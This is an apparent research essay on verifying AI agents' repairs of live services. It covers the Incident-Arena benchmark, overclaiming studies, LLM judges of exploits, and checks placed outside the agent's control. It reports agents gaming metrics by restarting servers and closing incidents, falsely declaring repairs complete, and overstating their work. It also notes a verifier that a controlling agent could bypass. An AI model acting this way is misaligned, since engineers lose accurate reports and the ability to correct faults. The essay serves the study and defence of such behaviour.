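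Suppose the shop's database can handle only 500 requests a minute, 1,000 are arriving, and nearly all of them time out. If the agent immediately turns away half of the requests, the other 500 succeed, which is a large improvement for customers. The failure rate among admitted requests returns to 0.2%, which the agent could easily mistake for the end of the outage. The rate is still about 50% when the rejected requests are counted, and the agent should use that figure to decide whether it has finished.

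A restart can be just as misleading when the fault returns. The memory leak crashes the shop's servers every six hours, and each time the agent restarts them, sees the alert clear and closes the incident. That adds up to 28 apparently resolved incidents a week. If the agent also handles ten other incidents a week and repairs six, its recorded success rate is 89% (34 of 38) instead of 60%. The owners might give it more autonomy as a result, even though it never repaired the leak.

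The same restart would be a good stopgap if the agent reported it as temporary and somebody kept looking for the leak. Unless both conditions are met, the restart counts as gaming the metrics, whatever the agent intended. If the agent looks for the leak but doesn't report the restarts, an engineer may see healthy metrics and install the same code elsewhere. If it reports every restart as temporary but nobody follows up, the leak goes unrepaired despite the reports.

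The agent should keep the incident open after the alert clears, perhaps at a lower priority. It should record what it did, what it believes is still wrong and who will deal with it. A temporary measure also needs an expiry time. If the agent has to raise the alert's limit from 2% to 5% while engineers replace a payment provider, the limit should return to 2% automatically after two hours, so that the alert fires again if everyone forgets about the change.

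In *Incident-Arena*, Fu and colleagues count it as an exploit when a model deliberately substitutes a temporary recovery for a lasting repair. They found that every model attempted gaming of some kind. The rule is fair for a test of complete repairs, but on a live service, an agent that can't find the leak at three in the morning should restart the servers and leave a clear account for the engineers.

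The engineers may then decide not to fix the leak. If they plan to replace the program next month, restarting it every five hours until then could be less work than finding the fault. But an agent that closes the incident after each restart makes that choice for them, because they can make it only if they know about the leak.

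## An experiment on when agents stop: Incident-Arena

An agent that closes an incident implies that the service works again and will keep working. Fu and colleagues measured how often this is true. In *Incident-Arena*, an agent repairs a faulty application and declares the repair finished, and a hidden check then tests the result. By their count, about four in ten declarations were correct.

### The tasks and the two gates

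The benchmark has 20 tasks on three live applications. Thirteen tasks use a workplace chat program that Fu and colleagues modelled on Slack, six use the business software ERPNext, and one uses Saleor, an online shop. Each task has one to three planted faults, such as a limit on database connections that is too low. In 15 of the tasks, the trouble appears only under load.

The agent has one hour. It can read the application's metrics and logs but can't alter them, and it can change the application only through a limited set of commands. Fu and colleagues tested ten models, each working through a coding program such as Claude Code or Codex. They ran every task three times at each level of reasoning effort the model offered, for a total of 3,000 runs.

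After the agent stops, the repair has to pass two gates:

- The outcome gate measures latency, the error rate and the share of requests that succeed for 180 seconds while fresh traffic arrives. Fu and colleagues set the limits by measuring the healthy application before any agent started.
- The safety gate restarts the affected service or sets off the fault's trigger again, then tests whether the repair is still in place. It also tests whether the agent kept to the permitted changes and left protected data intact.

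Ordinary program code determines whether an agent passes a task, and missing evidence counts as a failure. For every task, Fu and colleagues confirmed that a scripted reference repair passed and that doing nothing failed.

A careful agent could do much of what the outcome gate does by watching the metrics under traffic for three minutes. But if harm begins after a random delay averaging an hour, as in the earlier example, three minutes of watching would reveal only about 5% of harmful changes. The safety gate partly makes up for this by causing a restart or a trigger instead of waiting for one. SREGym's check does not cause either.

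Averaged over all levels of effort, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. The two weakest models passed about 26%. With only 20 tasks, the 95% intervals are wide (43% to 74% for GPT-6 Astra and 39% to 69% for Opus 5.5), so the experiment doesn't settle which of the two is better. The results also depend heavily on the chat program. Most of its faults differ in kind from those in ERPNext, so comparing the applications can't show which kind of fault is harder.

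### Correct repairs that still failed

The reference solution for each task is a small set of actions. Agents took the first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, and usually took the other correct actions soon afterwards if they took them at all. Fu and colleagues had usable records of the agents' actions for 2,967 runs:

| Actions from the reference solution | Runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
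| All of them | 1,638 (55%) | 966 (59%) |
| Some or none | 1,329 (45%) | 73 (5.5%) |

So 672 runs failed even though the agent had taken every correct action. Fu and colleagues attribute 340 of these failures to the outcome gate alone. In those runs, the agent had done nothing forbidden and its repair lasted, but the service was still unhealthy when the agent declared it repaired.

In some of the 340 runs, the repair needed more time, for example because a restart was still in progress. More often, the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records or a long queue, and most of these services did not become healthy during the three-minute check. Waiting a little longer would therefore have been enough in only some of the runs, and in the others the agent still had work to do.

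Suppose the bicycle shop's email program breaks and leaves 1,200 order confirmations unsent. An agent repairs the program. It can now send 50 emails a minute, but 40 new orders arrive every minute, so the queue shrinks by ten emails a minute and takes two hours to clear. The first customer to order after the repair waits 24 minutes for a confirmation. The agent has removed the cause, but it should also add sending capacity until the queue is gone.

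Nearly all the other failures in this group, 329 of them, involved the safety gate. In 145 runs, the agent moved a recurring maintenance job to another second that was still unsafe. In 38, the agent corrected the limit on database connections but later raised it above the permitted maximum. Fu and colleagues describe such agents as undoing their own success.

They conclude that knowing when to stop is the agents' main bottleneck. This claim is too strong if it means stopping after a correct repair, because in about two thirds of the failures with usable records, the agent never took all the correct actions. It is more convincing if it also covers agents that stop before completing the repair.

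The published counts don't all agree. The analysis of failures covers 1,948 of the 3,000 runs, which leaves 1,052 passes, but the results by task and by model both add up to 1,139. This discrepancy doesn't change the main finding, because even if all 87 extra passes came from runs in which the agent took every correct action, the pass rate in that group would rise only from 59% to 64%. The figure of 340 is less certain, because in a separate breakdown by gate, only 246 of all 3,000 runs failed the outcome gate alone.

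### Partial and temporary repairs

Fu and colleagues sorted the 1,948 failures by what went wrong. One run can appear in several rows:

| What went wrong | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| A planted fault or its damage remained | 809 |
| The repair did not last | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still unhealthy | 756 |
| The agent changed something the task did not permit | 448 |
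| The agent never declared the repair finished | 317 |

The clearest evidence on partial repairs comes from the 12 tasks with more than one fault. In 595 runs, the agent took some but not all of the correct actions. It declared the repair complete in 549 of these runs (92%), yet only 15 of the 595 passed. Keeping a partial repair is often right, but these agents also treated it as a full recovery.

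Checking the metrics more carefully could have prevented many of the 756 declarations in the third row, because the service was visibly outside its limits under traffic. It would have helped much less with the 782 repairs that did not last. Those repairs were in place when the agent declared success, but failed after a restart or the next trigger. For example, a change made only in the running program, and not in its saved configuration, would be lost on restart. To find this out beforehand, the agent has to inspect the saved configuration or restart the program, and a restart may briefly interrupt the service.

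The forbidden changes are also hard to see in health metrics. Of the 439 of these failures where Fu and colleagues could identify the setting involved, 261 (about 60%) included a change to a part of the system other than the one with the fault. Such a change may do no immediate harm, but it leaves the system different from what its owners think it is.

Agents can also fail to stop. In 325 runs, the agent ran out of time or steps before declaring the repair finished, although it had repaired the application in eight of them. Running out of time or steps accounted for 32% of GPT-6 Astra's failures but only 5% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Fu and colleagues point out that agents usually had no clock, so some may not have known how little time was left.

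### One successful test write

A separate stress test shows how an agent can sincerely report a repair that didn't last. Fu and colleagues modified an ERPNext task so that an outside process put the database fault back about once a second. The agent couldn't reach that process, so no repair could last. At the end, the agent had to report whether it had resolved the fault.

Incident-Arena ran the same model and coding program 17 times on the original task and 17 times on the modified one. On the original, the agent repaired the fault and reported this correctly every time. On the modified task, it falsely reported success in 11 runs and reported failure in the other six. The outcome gate rejected all 11 of those false reports.

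Before each false report, the agent had written a test entry to the database, and the write had succeeded because it fell in the short gap before the fault returned. This was likely, because a fault that returns once a second will still be absent about 80% of the time if the agent tests the database a fifth of a second after repairing it. Ten quick writes in the same gap would have been hardly better than one. A single write ten seconds later would almost certainly have failed, unless the agent had just repeated the repair.

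With only 17 runs, the true rate of false reports could be from about 40% to 85%. Fu and colleagues offer the test as evidence about their check, not about agents in general. A fault that returns every second is unusual, but faults that return more slowly are common. Under Kubernetes, for example, software often resets a component to its saved configuration, which can reverse an agent's change minutes after a successful test.

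Agents that use websites make a similar mistake. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested them on sites that the researchers had disrupted. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared nearly every disrupted task complete, but between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return an item to a shop, received a forged success message, and stopped without checking the order's status.

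Coding agents also draw broad conclusions from narrow tests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found 235 claims that overstated what the agents had achieved. In 56, the agent had inferred that something worked from a completed step or a limited check. One agent assured its user that a program would start normally, although the agent's test had never run the program's actual services.

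Misleading evidence can't explain every false report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents sets of files to review and recorded which ones they opened. There was no health metric to misread, and an agent's own record showed what it had done. Agents still left out at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews they explicitly claimed to have covered everything. The test was lenient, since one distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as opened. Better metrics would therefore remove only one cause of false reports of success, because an agent can also claim more than it has checked.

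### Whether waiting helps

A surprising result in *Incident-Arena* concerns the time between an agent's last correct action and its declaration. Among runs with every correct action, the agents that declared success soonest did best:

| Time before declaring success | Runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 minutes | 441 | 72% |
| 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 60% |
| 10 minutes or more | 143 | 19% |

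This seems to contradict the advice to watch a service before closing an incident. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern within individual tasks, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't explain it. On 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, agents that declared success within two minutes passed more often than those that took at least five. The average difference was 20 percentage points.

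But two runs of the same task can still differ. Suppose 100 agents make the same correct repair to the bicycle shop. In 60 runs, the shop recovers at once, so the agents stop within two minutes, and 54 of them pass. In the other 40, the agents see that customers are still queued. None of these agents would pass if they stopped immediately, but they keep working and ten eventually pass. The quick agents have a pass rate of 90% and the slow ones 25%, even though continuing to work helped the slow ones.

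The slow agents also had more time to damage a good repair. Among runs in which the agent took every correct action, 70% passed if it changed nothing afterwards and 53% passed if it made further changes. Even if every slow agent had made further changes and no quick agent had, the 17-point average difference would explain only about a third of the 53-point gap between the fastest and slowest groups. Either the slow agents' late changes were unusually harmful or, more likely, many of these agents were already dealing with a service that hadn't recovered.

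Fu and colleagues report waiting times and further changes separately, so their results can't show what happened to agents that only watched. To find out, they could interrupt agents just after the last correct action and randomly assign half to stop immediately and half to watch the metrics for five minutes first. Either way, an agent on a live service can't apply the two-minute limit, because it doesn't know which of its actions was the last correct one.

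Frequent checking shows a similar pattern. Agents that made nine or more read-only checks after the repair passed 52% of the time, compared with 63% to 66% for those that made fewer. Again, agents probably checked more when something still looked wrong. Some checks can also do damage. In one *InfraBench* task, an agent had to recover a SQLite database from a log of recent changes. Opening the database before copying the log could discard the information needed for the recovery, and 13 of the 18 combinations of agent and model made this mistake at least once.

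Fu and colleagues recommend verifying a repair under load and then leaving it alone. This is sensible as long as the agent leaves the repair alone because the metrics are healthy. If they aren't, the agent should look for remaining damage before it changes the repair.

### More reasoning effort

Eight of the ten models offered five levels of reasoning effort, which control how much a model works through a problem before it acts. Across these eight models, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest. The 95% interval for the difference is −4.8 to +13.8 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. The average cost of a run rose from $1.46 to $3.38, so each successful repair cost about $3.70 at the lowest level and $7.70 at the highest.

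The tasks with several faults gained 9.7 points, while those with a single fault lost 3.1. Extra reasoning may therefore help an agent find a second fault, but the groups are too small to be sure. Extra reasoning can't replace a missing observation, so an agent that has seen only one test write succeed can't work out by thinking longer whether another would succeed ten seconds later.

Spending more on a different model doesn't reliably help either. In *InfraBench*, a full set of runs cost about $194 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $15 with Grok 4.5, yet Grok completed 75% of its attempts perfectly and Gemini 64%. One attempt took 1,630 steps. A long run can mean that an agent is repeating unsuccessful work, which is another reason not to treat effort as evidence of a good repair.

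### Judges who disagree about gaming

Fu and colleagues also looked for metric gaming and other attempts to pass the check without a proper repair. They used a suspicion score from 0 to 1, adapted from *SWE-Marathon* (2026). A score of at least 0.3 marks questionable behaviour, such as searching for solution files, even if it doesn't affect the result. A score of at least 0.85 marks a deliberate strategy to pass the check without making the intended repair.

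A language model read the record of each run and assigned the score. Fu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra for their main analysis and compared it with three other judges. All four judges scored the same 2,272 runs:

| Judge | Questionable or worse | Deliberate exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

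The number of deliberate exploits in these runs therefore ranges from none to about 73, depending on the judge. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 put a run in the same category only 44% of the time. They agreed better on which runs were more suspicious, with a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This suggests that much of their disagreement is about how suspicious a run must be to belong in a given category.

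The finding that every model attempted some kind of gaming comes from the strictest judge, and that judge's lower category includes actions that had no effect on the outcome. Nobody has established which judge is the most accurate. The comparison also leaves out 728 runs, mostly because at least one judge refused to score them, and those runs may differ from the rest.

Part of the difficulty is that a judge has to infer an agent's intentions from the record of its actions. The safety gate, by contrast, fails a repair if the fault returns when its trigger recurs, whatever the agent intended.

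## Checks the agent cannot see or alter

Unlike the designers of Incident-Arena, the owners of a live service have no list of its faults, so they need other checks to stand in for the ground truth. No single check covers all six premises, but each premise has a remedy:

| Premise | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The change caused the movement in the metric | A prediction written beforehand, and a comparison group that the agent didn't choose |
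| The movement is not noise | Limits and sample sizes fixed before the change |
| Harm shows within the observation window | A later verdict by a process that outlives the agent, and a repeat of the original trigger |
| Harm shows in the metrics | Test purchases and reports from users |
| Undo restores the earlier state | A dry run and a trial undo on one server |
| Only a real improvement moves the metric | Checks that the agent can neither see nor alter |

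### What independence requires

These remedies add little if they repeat the agent's own mistakes. A check is independent of the agent's reading when it meets three conditions:

- It uses different data.
- It runs under different permissions, so the agent can't change the check, its limits or its result.
- It fails for different reasons, so whatever misleads the agent doesn't also mislead the check.

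Chemical engineers use a similar standard. AIChE's glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* defines a safeguard as independent only if neither the event that starts an accident nor any other safeguard can impair it. The consultancy Primatech adds that the conditions that made one safeguard fail must not disable the next.

Permissions are easy to get wrong. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026) is a case study of a system that checks agents' code before publishing it. The checks and the publishing program shared one virtual machine and one user account, and the verifier ran code that the agent had written. An attacker who controlled that machine could have bypassed the verifier. None of the study's drills had an agent try to reach the verifier.

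The third condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a program at the bicycle shop buys a tyre every minute and compares the charge with the catalogue. It uses its own data and its own account, but if the agent's change corrupted the catalogue, the charge will match the catalogue even though both are wrong, so the program needs to compare the charge with its own short list of correct prices.

A second language model often fails this condition too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers and measured how often they made the same mistakes. If *n* judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

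*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·ρ)

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, when one of them is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

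*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, which suggests choosing a reviewer from a different developer. However, this made almost no difference among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested. Using a different type of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and language models tended to make the same mistakes. None of these experiments involved live systems, but they are a good reason not to treat a second model's approval as an independent measurement.

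### Google's actuation layer

Google separates the agent that chooses a repair from the software that carries it out. AI Operator can't run a mitigation itself. It sends a request to a control layer called Actus, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe in three stages:

1. Actus offers the agent a limited list of tools, fills in the details of its request and turns it into a concrete plan.
2. It performs a dry run, confirms that the action concerns an open incident, and looks for other actions in progress that might conflict.
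3. It carries out the plan and polls the infrastructure to find out whether the mitigation succeeded.

Google's risk assessment also accounts for current releases, other incidents and the time of day. For example, moving traffic away from a site may be safe in the morning but dangerous at the evening peak. If the risk is high or the system is in an unusual state, Actus withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and sends the plan to an engineer for approval. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent's actions at once.

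This design meets the condition on permissions, but it is less clear that it independently checks whether the repair worked. Polling the infrastructure can confirm that traffic has left a faulty site, but customers may still be unable to buy anything, and AI Operator treats a cleared alert as the end of the incident.

### Golden data

Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents and compares their answers with labels of three grades. Automatic rules produce the Bronze labels. Programs also produce the Silver labels, but Google calibrates these against Gold labels, which human experts have verified. A proposed mitigation counts as correct only if it matches the label exactly, including the program and version to restore, so an agent that suggests only "roll back" gets no credit.

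The human labels matter because an automatic labeller can share the agent's mistakes. Suppose the labeller and the agent are each right in 90% of incidents. If their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, they agree in 81% of incidents, so the agent scores below its true accuracy. If the same misleading alerts always lead both to the same wrong answer, they agree in every incident and the agent scores 100%.

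Gold labels can also be wrong. When an engineer declares an incident over, Google's software suggests which mitigations ended it, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestions. A tired engineer may accept a plausible suggestion too quickly, or credit a restart for a recovery that began when traffic fell. Exact matching also marks an agent wrong if it finds a different repair that would have worked. Even with perfect labels, these tests only measure how well an agent chose repairs for past incidents, not whether a new repair worked.

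### Reports from users

Detectr, another Google system, looks for signs of outages in what people write on social media, in forums and to customer support. It discards irrelevant posts, groups similar complaints, removes groups that are probably noise and writes a report for engineers. It can help detect masked faults because a customer who paid the wrong price can complain even if every metric is healthy. Its data also differs from the agent's, and it usually fails for different reasons.

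The main weakness of a check based on customer complaints is that it needs enough of them to reveal a pattern. Suppose one affected customer in 200 writes to the bicycle shop, and the shop needs three similar messages to recognise a problem. If new code overcharges all 40 customers who order each minute, the third message arrives after about 15 minutes. If the code rejects cards from one bank, which affects one order a minute, the third message takes about ten hours.

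In The Prodcast's *The One with Denia del Cid*, a Google engineer describes a related tool that searches support cases. Her team counts it as a success when the tool finds an outage before the ordinary alerts do. This measures the tool's speed but not how often it raises false alarms.

Google has published few measurements of these systems. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that Detectr has reduced the impact of outages on customers by "hundreds of cumulative hours", but give no rate of false alarms or misses. In a controlled comparison, a tool that suggests likely causes to engineers cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Dashboards that gather evidence for engineers cut it by about 44% in the incidents they support. Neither tool evaluates repairs. AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but the paper gives no success rate for it, nor any count of the harmful actions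 Actus has stopped or the good ones it has delayed.

### Test purchases and repeated triggers

A synthetic transaction is an artificial request that goes through a service as a customer's would. It tests whether a function works, while a status field may show only that a program is running. The shop's version could buy a tyre with a voucher, compare the charge with its own price list, read the order back from another server ten seconds later, check that the confirmation email arrived, and cancel the order. It should enter through the public website, and the agent should not be able to tell its purchases from real ones. (Fu and colleagues' hidden gates include similar tests, such as reading data back after writing it.)

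A test purchase quickly reveals when a function that customers rarely use has failed completely. It would have caught the deleted voucher service within a minute, even at four in the morning. Test purchases take much longer to reveal a partial fault. If 10% of voucher purchases fail, a program that makes one each minute needs about 22 minutes for a 90% chance of seeing a single failure. The shop still needs to monitor its ordinary error rate, which covers far more requests.

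Engineers use such tests alongside other signals. The team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service, has alarms for synthetic probes as well as for availability and response times, according to *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026). The team's agent investigates the alarms, and an engineer decides what to do.

Repeating the original trigger tests whether the fault will return. If the shop's outage began when the servers reloaded their settings, the control layer can reload them on one repaired server. It should also reload them on an unrepaired server, because if that server stays healthy too, the test doesn't show whether the repair worked. Some triggers are too dangerous to repeat. For example, emptying the shop's only cache during the evening rush could overload the database.

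### Who accepts the repair, and how many tries it gets

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for agents that help run the equipment and networks at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. It recommends keeping the conditions for accepting a repair outside the agent's conversation, so that they survive if another agent takes over. The agent's own account can't certify that the work is complete. If several hosts can't transfer files to shared storage, for example, an independent test of the transfers should decide whether they have recovered. The paper also warns against treating several agents as independent sources of evidence when they have all read the same logbook entry. It doesn't report a trial of these recommendations.

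A passed check should also stop counting when the system changes. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a system for agents that reconfigure networks, in which any successful repair command makes all earlier evidence out of date. The system must then collect new evidence before accepting the result. This rule would help with the agents in Incident-Arena that corrected a setting and later broke it again.

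The same design allows at most one round of repair after a failed check. In the earlier example of incidents of unequal difficulty, stopping after two attempts instead of ten would cut the share of accepted repairs that are false from 36% to 24%. But it would also cut the share of incidents that the agent truly repairs from 44% to 25%, and people would have to handle the rest.

The owners must also decide how much to tell the agent about a failed check. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents that were told only that verification had failed fixed between a third and a half of the errors they had missed. Without knowing what was wrong, they also broke things that had worked before, raising the rate of such regressions by 3 to 9 percentage points. The paper argues for telling the agent what is wrong instead of giving it more attempts. But an agent that knows exactly which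 voucher the shop tests could make only that voucher work. A reasonable compromise is to report the broken function ("voucher payments fail") and keep the test purchase secret.

### One repair from start to finish

At 6 p.m., 30% of requests to the bicycle shop begin to fail. The agent concludes that a large image cache leaves each server short of memory, and proposes halving the cache. The new size takes effect only after a restart, which also frees memory, so a before-and-after comparison could make it look as if the smaller cache fixed the problem when the restart did.

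1. The agent writes down a prediction. With the smaller cache, a server should fail at most 10% of its requests within five minutes, and a server restarted with the old cache should stay near 30%. The control layer stores this where the agent can't edit it. The owners set the limits for accepting a repair long before the outage.
2. The control layer performs a dry run and checks that nobody else is changing the same servers. It then halves the cache on one server and restores it, to confirm that the undo works.
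3. It picks ten servers at random and restarts them one at a time, five with the smaller cache and five with the old one. The other ten keep running untouched.
4. The first window lasts five minutes, in which each group of five servers receives about 1,250 requests. If the cache made no difference, the two groups' failure rates would typically differ by about two percentage points, so the owners' limit of ten points leaves plenty of room for chance.
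5. Meanwhile, a separate program makes test purchases on the changed servers with its own account. Since one purchase in ten may still fail, it tries each kind up to three times and reports a fault only if all three fail, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand.

The control layer then applies a fixed rule:

| Smaller cache compared with a restart alone | Test purchases | Action |
|---|---|---|
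| At least 10 points better | All kinds work | Install the change on every server and begin the second window |
| At least 10 points better | One kind fails | Go no further and call an engineer |
| Less than 10 points better, or worse | Any result | Undo the change and allow the agent one more proposal |

In the second row, the signals conflict. Undoing the change would bring back the failures on five servers, while installing it everywhere might stop every customer from using a voucher. An engineer can weigh these risks, but while the agent waits for an answer, about 225 requests fail each minute on the fifteen servers that still have the old cache. The owners should therefore also decide in advance what happens if nobody answers within ten minutes.

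If both restarted groups recover, the third row applies and the control layer restores the old cache size. Restarting the remaining servers is then a sensible stopgap, and the incident stays open.

Suppose instead that the smaller cache works and all twenty servers have it by 6:15 p.m. The second window runs until nine the next morning, which covers the expiry of the price list, the 2 a.m. clean-up and a possible memory leak. The agent's session has ended, so a scheduled process reads the metrics, repeats the test purchases and restarts one server. At 2:05 a.m. the failure rate is a normal 0.2%, but three voucher purchases fail in a row. An agent that relied on the failure rate would have closed the incident the evening before and missed these failures. Undoing the cache change would probably bring back the outage, and nothing suggests it would fix the vouchers, so the process leaves the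 change in place and calls an engineer, who receives the prediction, the readings and the failed purchases.

### What the checks cost

Each of these checks is also a metric and can be wrong. The test purchases might fail because the shop's test card expired, or pass because they never use the broken option. A fallible check still helps if it is wrong about different changes than the agent's reading is, although each extra check also stops some good changes. The shop can test its check by occasionally breaking vouchers on a spare server and confirming that the test purchases fail there and pass on a healthy server.

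Waiting can also mean more failed requests for users. Google Cloud notes that every minute of poor service uses up the error budget, the amount of failure a service's owners are prepared to accept. If the smaller cache works, the shop's five-minute trial causes at most about 1,125 extra failed requests, because fifteen of the twenty servers don't have it yet. The original outage causes that many in just under four minutes. Customers already have the repair during the second window, so they lose nothing by the wait unless the checks find harm. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect ordinary waiting times to become a bottleneck as AI increases the number of changes, and want automated checks that judge a system's health much faster. Faster checks would shorten the first window, but a check at 6 p.m. still couldn't show the effects of a clean-up that runs at 2 a.m.

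Human approval is the hardest of these checks to scale. Google warns that reviewing four to ten times as much code line by line would exhaust reviewers and lead them to approve changes without reading them. The same could happen to an engineer who approves 50 sensible repairs in a row. Actus reduces the number of requests by requiring approval only for risky actions. At Kiro, 96.9% of the agent's actions only read data, so few would need approval.

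Fewer requests don't guarantee careful decisions. Kiro's engineer receives a finished diagnosis with the alternatives ruled out, and can reply with a single sentence. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) points out that an earlier answer can focus a second AI agent's check but can also bias it toward that answer, and people are open to the same influence. The shop could show its engineer the raw readings before the agent's explanation. It could also occasionally include a known bad proposal to test whether the engineer rejects it.

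### Leaving the verdict to a rule

In the shop's protocol, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes the repair, but a fixed rule determines whether the change stays. This follows one of Google's principles, that AI need not replace processes that ordinary automation already handles well. Undoing a change when a metric crosses a limit is such a process, and Meta's Service Health Checker already does this for every code and configuration change. Engineers can test a rule on past incidents before relying on it, and a persuasive explanation from the agent doesn't change the result.

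Simple checks can also be more precise than attempts to interpret an agent's behaviour. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compared fixed checks on agents' work with a monitor that looked for unusual behaviour in the same runs. The checks caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 cases, while the monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. With so few cases, the checks' true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%.

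The agents in Luo and colleagues' study checked their work more than 99% of the time, so reminding an agent to verify would achieve little. When they found a real error, they repaired it only about half the time. After a failed check, returning to a known state is often better than adding another repair on top of the last one, as long as the undo works. During an outage, undoing a repair returns the system to the original fault, but it removes any harm the repair added.

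A rule can't deal with unforeseen faults, and it shouldn't reverse a change that has no safe undo. An agent reading the logs might notice that every failed order used the same bank, a pattern that no limit covers. The agent should therefore be able to stop a change that the rule would keep, but it should not be able to overrule the rule's decision to stop one. Luo and colleagues' results support this division, because the agents were much more reliable when they reported errors than when they reported none. But so few routine releases do harm that most of an agent's objections to them would be mistaken, so an objection to a routine release should pause it for a second check instead of undoing it.
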